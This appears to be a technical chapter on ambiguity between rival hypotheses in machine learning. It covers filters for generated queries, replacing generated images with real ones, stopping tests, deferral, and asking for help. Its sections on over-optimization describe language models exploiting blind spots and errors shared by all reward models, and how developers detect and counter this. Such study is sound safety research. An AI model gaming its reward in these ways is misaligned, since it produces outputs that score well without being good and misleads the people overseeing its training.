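Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran a similar study with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. Their program starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and alters its latent code until the classifier changes its answer. It keeps every number in the code within the range seen in training, which is itself a simple plausibility filter. A total of 364 people then judged the images, two per image. With the larger of two step sizes, both assessors accepted the following shares:

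| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% | 40% |
| House numbers | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| Small photos of animals and vehicles | 31% | 32% | 62% |
| Teddy bears | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| Pizzas | 80% | 87% | 100% |

The VAE results for teddy bears and pizzas come from only 14 and 25 images, because the VAEs rarely produced a usable starting image for these tasks. Assessors could answer "another real-world object" in these tasks, which may have made it easier for an image to count as valid. Images on which the assessors disagreed count as failures here, so the shares are not directly comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella, who left such images out.

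The benefit of a filter therefore depends on the task as well as the generator. A developer who generates images of pizzas with a diffusion model hardly needs a filter, but without one, most queries about house numbers would waste a person's time.

The program stops as soon as the classifier changes its answer, so many of its images probably lie near a boundary between classes, where people may also be unsure. The diffusion model's valid images kept their original label 86% of the time for pizzas but only 18% for house numbers. Maryam and colleagues decided against automated filters because they check only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label has changed.

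### Why raw likelihood misleads

A simpler filter would reject images to which a generative model assigns a low probability density, but it could let through images unlike the model's training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports that models trained on small photos of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photos like those in their training data.

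The cause can be the same as in the earlier Gaussian example, where the most probable vector practically never occurs. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model treats them as independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average log-density of images with variance s is then

constant − 3,072 · s / 2

For images like the training data, s is 1. Low-contrast images from another source might have the same mean but a variance of 0.5, which would make their average log-density 768 higher.

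A filter could also reject images with an unusually high likelihood. In this example, the log-density of real images has a standard deviation of only about 39, so a gap of 768 would be easy to detect. But if smooth sand has less contrast than grass, such a filter might reject the cow on sand because its likelihood is too high. Reconstruction error has a related weakness, since simple images tend to be easy to reconstruct.

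Fukiage tested comparing an edited photo with its original. This avoids part of this problem, but it can't be done with an image generated from scratch, which has no original.

### What a filter removes

A filter with a high overall pass rate can still remove many of the informative queries, meaning those on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidate queries, of which 100 are informative. If a filter passes 95% of the other 900 but only half of the informative ones, it keeps 905 candidates, or 90.5%. Only 50 of these are informative, so the informative share falls from 10% to 5.5%. The pass rate to report is therefore the one among informative candidates, which is 50% in this example.

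Even that pass rate can hide the loss of every candidate of one kind. Suppose the 100 informative candidates are 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. If the filter removes half of each kind, the pass rate is 50% and the remaining images can still separate all four rules from the earlier table. If it removes every camel on grass, the pass rate is also 50%, but no remaining image can eliminate the "either" rule. To detect this, a developer can group the candidates by the hypotheses' answers and calculate a pass rate for each group.

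Some of the rejections will be correct, because hypotheses also disagree on images that nobody can read. The developer therefore needs people to look at some of the rejected candidates. Suppose people can label 45 of the 50 informative candidates that passed the filter and 30 of the 50 that it rejected. The filter has then raised the share of queries that people can label from 75% to 90%, but it has kept 45 of the 75 such queries, or 60%.

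Whether filtering is worthwhile depends partly on how people can answer. If they label readable images correctly and can choose "cannot tell" for the rest, an evenly divided query yields 0.75 bits on average without the filter and 0.90 bits with it. If they have to guess on the unreadable images, it yields 0.46 bits without the filter and 0.71 bits with it. Offering "cannot tell" therefore reduces the need for the filter, without discarding any usable queries.

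A developer can detect a badly set filter with a small sample, such as 20 randomly chosen informative candidates that the filter rejected. If people cannot label any of them, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such candidates are usable. If people can label half of them, the filter is too strict.

A developer who has a few real photos of cows on sand can test the filter even more easily by running it on them before generating anything. The photos can also help set the threshold. DAIV's procedure could separate unusual images that people have labeled confidently from generated images that they could not label, instead of separating digits from clothing. The threshold would then depend on what people can judge rather than on what the training set contains.

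### Replacing a generated query with a real input

To replace a generated image, a developer converts the image and every photo in the pool into lists of features, then picks the photo whose features are closest to the image's. People never see the generated image, so slight distortions in it do not matter.

However, the closest photo may no longer distinguish between the hypotheses. If the generated image shows a cow on sand and the pool contains no such photo, the search might return a cow on dry yellow grass or a camel on similar sand. The animal rule and the background rule agree on each of these photos.

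The developer should therefore rescore the real candidates. For example, the developer could retrieve the 50 closest photos, calculate the acquisition score of each, and choose the photo with the highest score. If all 50 scores are close to zero, either the pool lacks a suitable photo or the features describe the wrong aspects of the image. If the features mostly capture backgrounds, the search would return photos of camels on beaches even if the pool contained a cow on sand.

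In high dimensions, even the closest real input can be far from a generated query. If inputs are spread evenly over d dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest one takes 2ᵈ times as many inputs, which is about 1,000 times as many in 10 dimensions and 4 billion times as many in 32. Sharma proves that a rich pool can replace constructed queries, but the pools this requires can be enormous.

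Replacement is also unnecessary if the developer can score the whole pool, because the best real input in it will score at least as high as any found by matching a generated image. Replacement makes more sense when there are too many candidates to score, or when the developer can search an archive but cannot run the hypotheses on everything in it.

### Info-Synth and pairs of items

Comparing items in pairs can easily produce too many candidates, because 500 items form about 125,000 pairs. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* presents Info-Synth, which calculates an ideal pair directly and then searches for a real pair to replace it.

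The method represents each item as a point in space and a user as another point, w, whose position it has to learn. The user tends to prefer the closer item. The probability that they choose p over q is

Φ( (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)) )

where Φ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. The numerator measures how much closer p is. The denominator grows with the distances, because the model assumes that people judge items far from their own taste less precisely.

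Suppose σ₀ is 0.5. If the items are 1 and 2 units from the user's ideal, the user chooses the closer one 81% of the time. If they are 10 and 11 units away, the user chooses the closer one only 57% of the time, although the gap between the items is the same. In a model with constant noise, the second choice would be easier, because the squared distances differ by 21 instead of 3.

Info-Synth keeps a Gaussian estimate of where the user's ideal lies. It centers the ideal pair of items on the mean of this estimate and separates them along the direction of greatest uncertainty. Each item lies very roughly √V from the mean, where V is the sum of the variances in all dimensions, and a numerical search finds the exact distance. The items move closer together as answers reduce the uncertainty.

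Replacing each item with its nearest real neighbor can make such a pair uninformative. In the earlier plate example, suppose the remaining hypotheses put the user's ideal speed between 4.5 and 5.5 meters per second. The algorithm generates a comparison of 4 with 6, which divides the hypotheses at 5, but the only recorded movements have speeds of 3, 4.4 and 6.8. The nearest replacements, 4.4 and 6.8, have a midpoint of 5.6, so the user would prefer 4.4 under every hypothesis. Comparing 3 with 6.8 would divide the hypotheses at 4.9, even though 3 is farther from 4 than 4.4 is.

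To find such replacements, Info-Synth estimates how much information each one would lose:

I(z\*) − I(z) ≈ ½ (z\* − z)ᵀ M (z\* − z)

Here z\* lists the coordinates of both items in the ideal pair, z lists those of a real pair, and I is the expected information in the answer. M is the negative of the matrix of second derivatives of I at z\*, and it describes how sharply the information falls as the pair moves away from the ideal in each direction. The formula has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a maximum.

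For instance, suppose M has a value of 4 for shifts of the midpoint and 0.2 for changes in spacing. Moving the midpoint by 0.3 loses ½ · 4 · 0.3² = 0.18 bits. Changing the spacing by 1 loses ½ · 0.2 · 1² = 0.10 bits. The second pair is more than three times as far from the ideal but loses less information.

The approximation is reliable only near the ideal pair, so Info-Synth uses it to make a shortlist and then calculates the information for each pair on it. When the items have many dimensions, M takes too long to compute, so the method makes the shortlist with a simpler penalty for pairs whose midpoint, direction or spacing is wrong.

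In tests with simulated users and ten-dimensional items, Info-Synth matched a search that calculated the information for every pair, and it selected queries faster. With 500 items, it did no better than a simpler approach that took several nearest neighbors of each ideal item and rescored all their combinations. With 100 items, the simpler approach eventually stopped improving while Info-Synth continued to improve. A pool of 100 items has only about 5,000 pairs, so the best pair is less likely to consist of close neighbors of the ideal items.

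In a four-dimensional test with 500 items, asking about the best real pair still led to worse estimates than asking about the ideal pair. But the users were simulated, so the test didn't measure any extra errors people might make on constructed items.

The researchers also tested the simpler shortlist on recorded preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair consisted of two summaries of the same post, so the method could not combine summaries freely. For the main test user, who had compared 1,874 pairs, predictions were about as accurate as with a full search, and selecting each query took much less time. Rescoring 20% of the pairs instead of 60% was even faster, but it took somewhat more queries to reach the same accuracy.

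### Generated ultrasound images as search keys

Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis*, apply the idea of replacement to medical images. During a thyroid examination, a radiologist may store 15 to 35 images but write a single conclusion, and only three to five of the images may directly show the finding. Someone then has to work out which ones. Their method, EvoDiff, selects images for an expert to label:

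1. A diffusion model generates ultrasound images, with guidance toward images that a classifier finds hard to diagnose.
2. At each step of generation, an evolutionary search tries small variations and penalizes those whose features do not resemble any known category.
3. The algorithm compares the features of the finished images with those of unlabeled real images.
4. An expert labels the most similar real images, and the generated ones play no further part.

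The guidance becomes stronger from round to round, so the early rounds retrieve clear cases and the later ones retrieve ambiguous cases.

EvoDiff searches for images on which a single classifier is uncertain, not images on which rival hypotheses make different predictions. It also selects real images only by their similarity to the generated ones, without rechecking the classifier's uncertainty, so the closest real image might be an easy case even when the generated image lies between two diagnoses.

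The researchers used 16,696 images of six body parts from 15 datasets. They compared EvoDiff with random selection and four other methods on eight of the datasets, each with six labeling budgets. With a standard image classifier, EvoDiff had the highest accuracy in 43 of the 48 settings and the second highest in the other five. On one breast dataset, for example, labeling 10% of the pool gave 80.8% accuracy with EvoDiff, 76.0% with Core-Set and 75.2% with random selection.

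The results were less consistent for a model pretrained on more than two million ultrasound images. On a fatty-liver dataset with 10% of the pool labeled, this model reached 95.5% accuracy with random selection but 84.2% with EvoDiff.

None of this shows whether retrieval itself is useful. Duan and colleagues tested EvoDiff without the evolutionary search and without the schedule from clear to ambiguous cases, but every version retrieved real images. The closest comparison is with a method that directly selects the real images about which a classifier is most uncertain:

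| Selection method | Appendix: 10% / 30% / 50% labeled | Thyroid: 10% / 30% / 50% labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.7 / 53.9 / 60.9 | 62.6 / 73.8 / 77.5 |
| Direct selection by uncertainty | 52.8 / 58.0 / 62.2 | 70.2 / 76.8 / 78.5 |
| EvoDiff with guidance only | 53.9 / 55.0 / 55.9 | 65.9 / 75.3 / 80.4 |
| EvoDiff without the schedule | 53.8 / 54.8 / 55.9 | 66.3 / 78.9 / 83.8 |
| Full EvoDiff | 56.5 / 59.8 / 63.7 | 70.5 / 81.3 / 86.6 |

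The figures are accuracies in percent. Without the schedule, EvoDiff beat direct selection in three of the six settings and lost in the other three. Much of the full method's advantage may therefore come from labeling easy cases first, which a developer could also do by scoring real images directly. The appendix results are especially uncertain because the test set contained only about 47 images.

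A clearer test would apply the same schedule to direct selection. Replacing the guided images with ordinary samples from the generator would also help, as would rescoring the retrieved images before labeling them. These changes would separate the effects of the schedule, the guidance and the retrieval.

EvoDiff takes far more computation than direct selection by uncertainty. One round took 6.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 19 seconds for direct selection. Generating the images took up almost all of the 6.8 hours, while retrieval took only about 34 seconds.

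Duan and colleagues estimate that EvoDiff requires 24% to 84% less annotation work than random selection for the same accuracy. They derived this range from the number of labels each method needed, then used timings from six radiologists to convert the labels into minutes. The estimate assumes that radiologists would spend equally long on images from either method, but EvoDiff is designed to select ambiguous images in later rounds. A saving of 24% would disappear if its images took a third longer to label, and a saving of 84% would fall to 68% if they took twice as long.

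The radiologists worked on random subsets, so the study did not measure how quickly or accurately they would label the images EvoDiff selects. On the random subsets, the senior radiologists were right 70% of the time on average and the junior ones 67%. They could make more errors on deliberately ambiguous images.

Retrieval may be more useful for finding rare cases. In one dataset, 18% of patients later had a cardiovascular event. With 10% of the pool labeled, the classifier detected 41.5% of these patients when EvoDiff selected the examples to label, 19.2% when they were chosen at random, and 17.7% when they were chosen directly by uncertainty. EvoDiff also produced more false alarms than random selection. It generates the same number of search images for each diagnosis, which may help it find examples of the rarer one. A developer could similarly generate equal numbers of images of cows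 on sand and camels on grass and use them to search a large archive.

Real images also come from patients whose later outcomes can be checked. Four radiologists tried to tell EvoDiff's generated images from real ones and were right 45% of the time, no better than chance. But a generated image has no patient behind it, so nobody can look up whether that person later had a heart attack. When a question requires a biopsy, a follow-up or another measurement, only real inputs can be labeled.

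### Choosing between a generated query and its replacement

When a person can label either a generated image or a real one, the developer can compare how much information each answer is expected to give. Suppose ten equally likely hypotheses remain. A generated image splits them five against five, but people mislabel it 15% of the time, about the error rate in the study by Reznik and colleagues. People mislabel the real candidate images 5% of the time.

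| Query | Division of hypotheses | Labeler error | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 5 against 5 | 15% | 0.39 bits |
| Real photo A | 4 against 6 | 5% | 0.69 bits |
| Real photo B | 2 against 8 | 5% | 0.49 bits |
| Real photo C | 1 against 9 | 5% | 0.30 bits |

Photos A and B are better queries than the generated image, even though they divide the hypotheses less evenly. Photo C is worse. Labeling a real photo on which all ten hypotheses agree would not help distinguish between them. If the search returns only such photos, the developer can show the generated image to two or three people and use it as the query if they all confidently give it the same label.

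## When to stop, and what to do with unresolved hypotheses

Most active learning projects stop when they reach a preset number of labels, according to *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (2021). For disambiguation, it is better to stop when the surviving hypotheses agree on almost every input the system will encounter. A developer can check this without new labels.

### The stopping test

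The developer draws a fresh random sample of deployment inputs, runs every surviving hypothesis on it, and counts the inputs on which at least two hypotheses disagree. If the true disagreement rate is η, the earlier formula (1 − η)ⁿ gives the probability that a sample of n independent inputs contains no disagreement. This probability is below 5% when η is more than about 3/n. So if the hypotheses agree on every input in a sample of 3,000, the developer can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.1% of deployment inputs. One disagreement in the sample raises this bound to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

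In the running example, where 0.05% of photos have mismatched backgrounds, a sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing no mismatch. A developer who cares about disagreements this rare needs about 6,000 photos. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million photos.

The sample has to be fresh because people have already labeled the pool inputs on which the hypotheses disagreed most, so using the rest of the pool would underestimate how much the hypotheses differ. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) tested a related stopping rule on both a leftover pool and a separate random sample. When the algorithm queried the inputs it was least certain about, the rule stopped earlier with the leftover pool. The developer should also draw the sample before applying any plausibility filter, since the filter may remove inputs on which the hypotheses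 disagree.

Repeating the test after every round of labels makes passing by luck more likely. Over ten rounds, a 5% chance of error per round can become a 40% chance overall. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can require 99.5% confidence in each round, which takes about 5,300 inputs instead of 3,000.

An older rule, from *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014), compares successive versions of one model. It stops when their predictions on an unlabeled set have settled, and it corrects for agreement by chance:

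agreement = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Aₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two models each label a random 1% of photos "camel", they agree on about 98% of all photos, so an observed agreement of 99% gives a corrected score of only about 0.5. The correction is useful whenever one label is rare. But stable predictions do not show that the ambiguity is gone, because predictions can stabilize when every version of the model relies on the background.

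The stopping test has a similar weakness, because it covers only the hypotheses the developer has trained. As with the earlier count of disagreements, passing the test is stronger evidence if the developer has also searched for rival hypotheses.

The test also covers only the conditions in the sample, so summer photos may not reveal a disagreement about snow. A developer can partly compensate by continuing to run the hypotheses side by side after deployment and repeating the queries if they disagree more often.

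### Why optimization weakens the test

A photo classifier has no influence over which photos it receives, but a system trained to maximize a learned reward influences which outputs the reward model has to score, because it learns to produce ones that score highly. Those can be the outputs on which the surviving reward functions differ.

Suppose two reward functions agree on all but one in 3,000 of a language model's responses, and the first function gives those exceptions its highest scores. A random sample of 3,000 responses contains no exceptions 37% of the time, so the stopping test could pass. But if the system writes 1,000 responses and keeps the one that the first function scores highest, it will choose an exception 28% of the time, rising to 96% with 10,000 responses.

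Researchers call it over-optimization when the learned reward keeps rising during training while the quality people care about stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions with lists of grading criteria as the reward. The score it was trained to raise kept rising and reached 72%, but a more trusted "gold" score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. By step 600, the model was worse than at step 240.

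Even an accurate measure of overall success can hide a specific failure. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with visual reward models, the task success rate rose while one specific failure became more common.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains over-optimization as a shift in distribution. Developers usually fit the reward model to responses the language model produced before reward training. If the reward model cannot match people's preferences everywhere, the best fit depends on which responses are in the data, and the best fit for the old responses is generally not the best fit for those the language model produces as training changes it. Even unlimited comparisons of the old responses would not solve this.

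Their method reuses the old comparisons but weights each one by

π_new(A) π_new(B) / (π_old(A) π_old(B))

where π(A) is the probability that the new or old language model writes response A. If the new model is twice as likely to write each response, the comparison counts four times as much. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks without any new labels. For disambiguation, however, weighting can only emphasize comparisons that people have already made. If the old model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing the deciding response, 10,000 comparisons almost certainly do not include it.

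A developer can also watch for the shift directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) counted how many tokens (word fragments) in a response fell outside what the model that wrote the responses in the reward data would plausibly have written. With ordinary training methods, this number rose sharply during over-optimization. A similar rise would be a good reason to repeat the stopping test.

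### Errors that all the reward models share

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every reward model makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

and their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, is

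σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error variance of the mean is 0.84σ², barely below the σ² of a single model. Their disagreement is only 0.16σ², so they appear reliable. Optimization can then exploit the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a system picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the mean score can overstate quality by an amount that grows as √(log K).

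They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. If every model overrates long responses by the same amount, the scores are identical to those accurate models would give if people really did prefer long responses. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs people to judge some of the highest-scoring outputs even when all the reward functions agree on them. ReQueST's reward-maximizing queries serve the same purpose.

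### Repeating the queries on the system's own outputs

The usual remedy for over-optimization is to alternate between training the system and collecting new labels:

1. Train the system on the current reward model.
2. Draw a fresh sample of its outputs and apply the stopping test to them.
3. Ask people about outputs on which the reward functions disagree, and about some of the highest-scoring ones.
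4. Retrain the reward functions and return to step 1.

One useful comparison is between a response from the newly trained system and one from the original, because it shows whether the training is an improvement under all the surviving functions.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this kind of retraining without selecting the comparisons by disagreement. In each round, a large reward model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in place of people. The gap between the learned reward and the large model's reward narrowed from round to round. Improvements leveled off after three rounds, and slight over-optimization remained after four.

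Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was also safer than continuing from the last version, which often failed to recover once it had learned to exploit the reward. No response confused the stand-in for human judges, so the experiment does not show how well people would have judged the later, stranger outputs.

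Retraining can also reinforce the reward model's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can happen when a system fills the new training data with outputs that exploit the reward model's blind spots. In the paper's small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Gauthier and colleagues prevented it by penalizing outputs that would push the next reward model toward overrating the system. Keeping the older comparisons in the training data, as Wolf and colleagues did, may also help, because the system's latest outputs then make up a smaller share.

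### Finding or staging the deciding case

The hypotheses may still disagree in deployment after people have labeled every useful allowed input. The most direct response is to get a real input that separates them. Searching by location or asking a farmer near the coast for one would be much faster than looking through random photos.

Staging the case can be even easier. A photographer could take a cow to a beach, or an engineer could put a dummy on a test track. This mainly takes time and equipment, but some situations are too dangerous or unethical to stage. Staged inputs can also introduce a new correlation. If every photo of a cow on sand shows the same cow on the same beach, a classifier that has memorized the beach will label them all correctly.

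How the developer uses staged cases in training also matters, because a few exceptions can have little effect in a large training set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a system with nearly optimal average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, but not if its largest shortfall from the best possible reward in any environment is nearly as small as it can be.

### Loosening the restriction in steps

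If real cases are unavailable, the developer can allow slightly less natural queries and check whether people still agree on the answers. With a generator, the developer does this by gradually lowering the realism weight λ and estimating the labeler error at each setting from the agreement between two people, as described earlier.

Suppose ten equally likely hypotheses remain, and lower values of λ produce queries that divide them more evenly but are harder to label:

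| λ | Division of hypotheses | Agreement between labelers | Estimated error | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 against 9 | 90.5% | 5% | 0.30 bits |
| 0.02 | 3 against 7 | 82% | 10% | 0.46 bits |
| 0.01 | 4 against 6 | 68% | 20% | 0.27 bits |
| 0 | 5 against 5 | 52% | 40% | 0.03 bits |

The developer should stop at λ = 0.02 in this example, because at the next step the loss from labeler error exceeds the gain from a better division. Most of the extra work is labeling each query twice. Even with 100 queries at each setting, the estimates are rough, since agreement on 82 of them is compatible with an error rate between about 6% and 15%. If nearly all the answers are the same, the developer should also use the chance-corrected formula.

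It is better to loosen only the part of the restriction that excludes the case that would decide between the rules. To test the background rule, a developer can allow unusual backgrounds while still rejecting distorted animals. Lowering λ would also allow distorted animals, which make the labels less reliable and don't help separate the rules.

### Asking which feature matters

Sometimes a person can settle the ambiguity without judging a strange input. If the developer asks whether the background should affect the label and the person says no, that answer eliminates the background rule and both mixed rules. Eliminating the same rules with photos would take two correct labels.

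Lee and colleagues suggest a visual version of this question. Grad-CAM highlights the region of an image that influences each head's prediction. If one head responds to the cow and another to the grass, a person can choose between them by looking at an ordinary training photo. This takes little effort and avoids the restriction, but it does not help if both rules use the same region. For example, one head could recognize a cow by its shape and another by its spots, and Grad-CAM might highlight the animal for both.

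Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, apply the idea to demonstrations. Their example is a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. They model the probability of a demonstration τ as proportional to

exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstrations. The robot therefore cannot tell whether the person does not mind if it goes near the laptop or was just concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

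Their method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle them, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In simulations, this produced better rewards than asking about random features. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature raised a normalized measure of performance by 0.021 on average. Performance fell by 0.018 when people received no guidance and by 0.016 when they only watched the robot's current behavior.

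These differences are statistically significant but small, and the robot always named the right feature in the study with people. The method also needs a list of candidate features, so it cannot generate queries about a feature that nobody has thought of.

### Deferring to a person

The developer can also deploy the system with the ambiguity unresolved and have it ask a person whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the theory of this approach, called selective classification, in 2010. A selective classifier consists of a prediction rule f and a selection rule g, which decides whether to use the prediction. Its coverage is the share of inputs that it accepts:

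coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

Its selective error is the error rate on the accepted inputs:

P(f(x) ≠ h\*(x) | g(x) = 1)

If the intended hypothesis h\* is among the survivors and the classifier accepts only inputs on which they all agree, its selective error is zero, because their shared answer is also h\*'s answer. *Activized Learning* can infer labels outside the disagreement region for the same reason. No selection rule can accept more inputs and still guarantee zero error, because wherever the survivors disagree, any answer contradicts at least one of them, and that one may be h\*.

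For a neural network, the full set of surviving hypotheses would disagree on almost every new input, so coverage would be close to zero. Developers therefore have to rely on a short list of trained hypotheses, and the zero-error guarantee holds only if the intended hypothesis is on that list.

If the hypotheses disagree on 0.05% of inputs, a service that processes a million photos a day has to defer 500 of them, which takes a person about 83 minutes at ten seconds each. This workload should fall over time, because every deferred photo is also a disambiguation query on a real input.

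Deferral helps only if the person can do better than the system. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best rule for deferring depends on the expert's performance, not only on the model's uncertainty. If a wildlife photo is too blurred for anyone to read, sending it to a person adds a delay without improving the answer.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent that acts over many steps also has to ask for help at the right time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run to the right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and a second agent trained under those conditions provided help.

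Asking for help improved the results, but agents that asked when they were unsure of their next action usually did so only at the far right wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as asking when an anomaly detector flagged the situation as unusual. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many came early enough to prevent the mistake.

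The agent's internal features apparently did not represent the coin, since the coin's position had never mattered in training. An agent can therefore be confident while pursuing the wrong goal. Comparing rival hypotheses could detect the problem only if one of them responds to the coin. Adding output heads to the agent's fixed features would probably not produce such a hypothesis, so the developer would have to train one from the raw images.

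*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 simulated environments, with a penalty for each step the expert controlled. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well, so any new method needs to be compared with random requests that incur the same penalty. None of the methods looked for disagreement between rival goals, so the results do not show how well that would work.

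Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with missing information and rewards them for asking questions that uncover it. After training, the agents asked more relevant questions and missed fewer gaps on new tasks, and the improvement carried over to a different type of task.

### Leaving a rare disagreement unresolved

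Some disagreements between hypotheses are not worth resolving. If the wrong hypothesis would mislabel 500 holiday photos in a million and each mistake costs a user the equivalent of one cent, the total cost is $5. A day spent photographing cows on beaches would cost much more. If the classifier also mislabels 2% of photos for other reasons, resolving the ambiguity would remove at most about one error in 40. Using strange queries to resolve the last disagreement could even make the classifier worse, because labelers can answer them incorrectly.

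This reasoning fails when a single error would be catastrophic. If the hypotheses disagree on 0.05% of decisions, and following the wrong hypothesis on any of those decisions causes a disaster, a system that follows the wrong hypothesis has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely but less than a 1% chance of getting through 10,000. A low average error rate is not enough in this case, because the system does not survive its first mistake and so cannot learn from it.

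*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The paper proves that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls toward zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

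If the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask for help less and less often while its added risk compared with the mentor approaches zero. This result also assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to actions with permanent effects. Its agent acts alone in situations close to those it has already asked about and asks for help in all others.

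The practical difficulty is choosing a measure of similarity. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so an agent that compared whole images might treat the new situation as familiar and never ask. When errors could be catastrophic, a developer should therefore have the system ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar or the surviving hypotheses disagree.

The system also has to query a person early enough for the answer to affect its action. A car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour covers 28 meters every second, so it cannot wait for a person to label what is on the road. It needs a default action that is acceptable under every remaining hypothesis, such as slowing down early for something that might be an animal.
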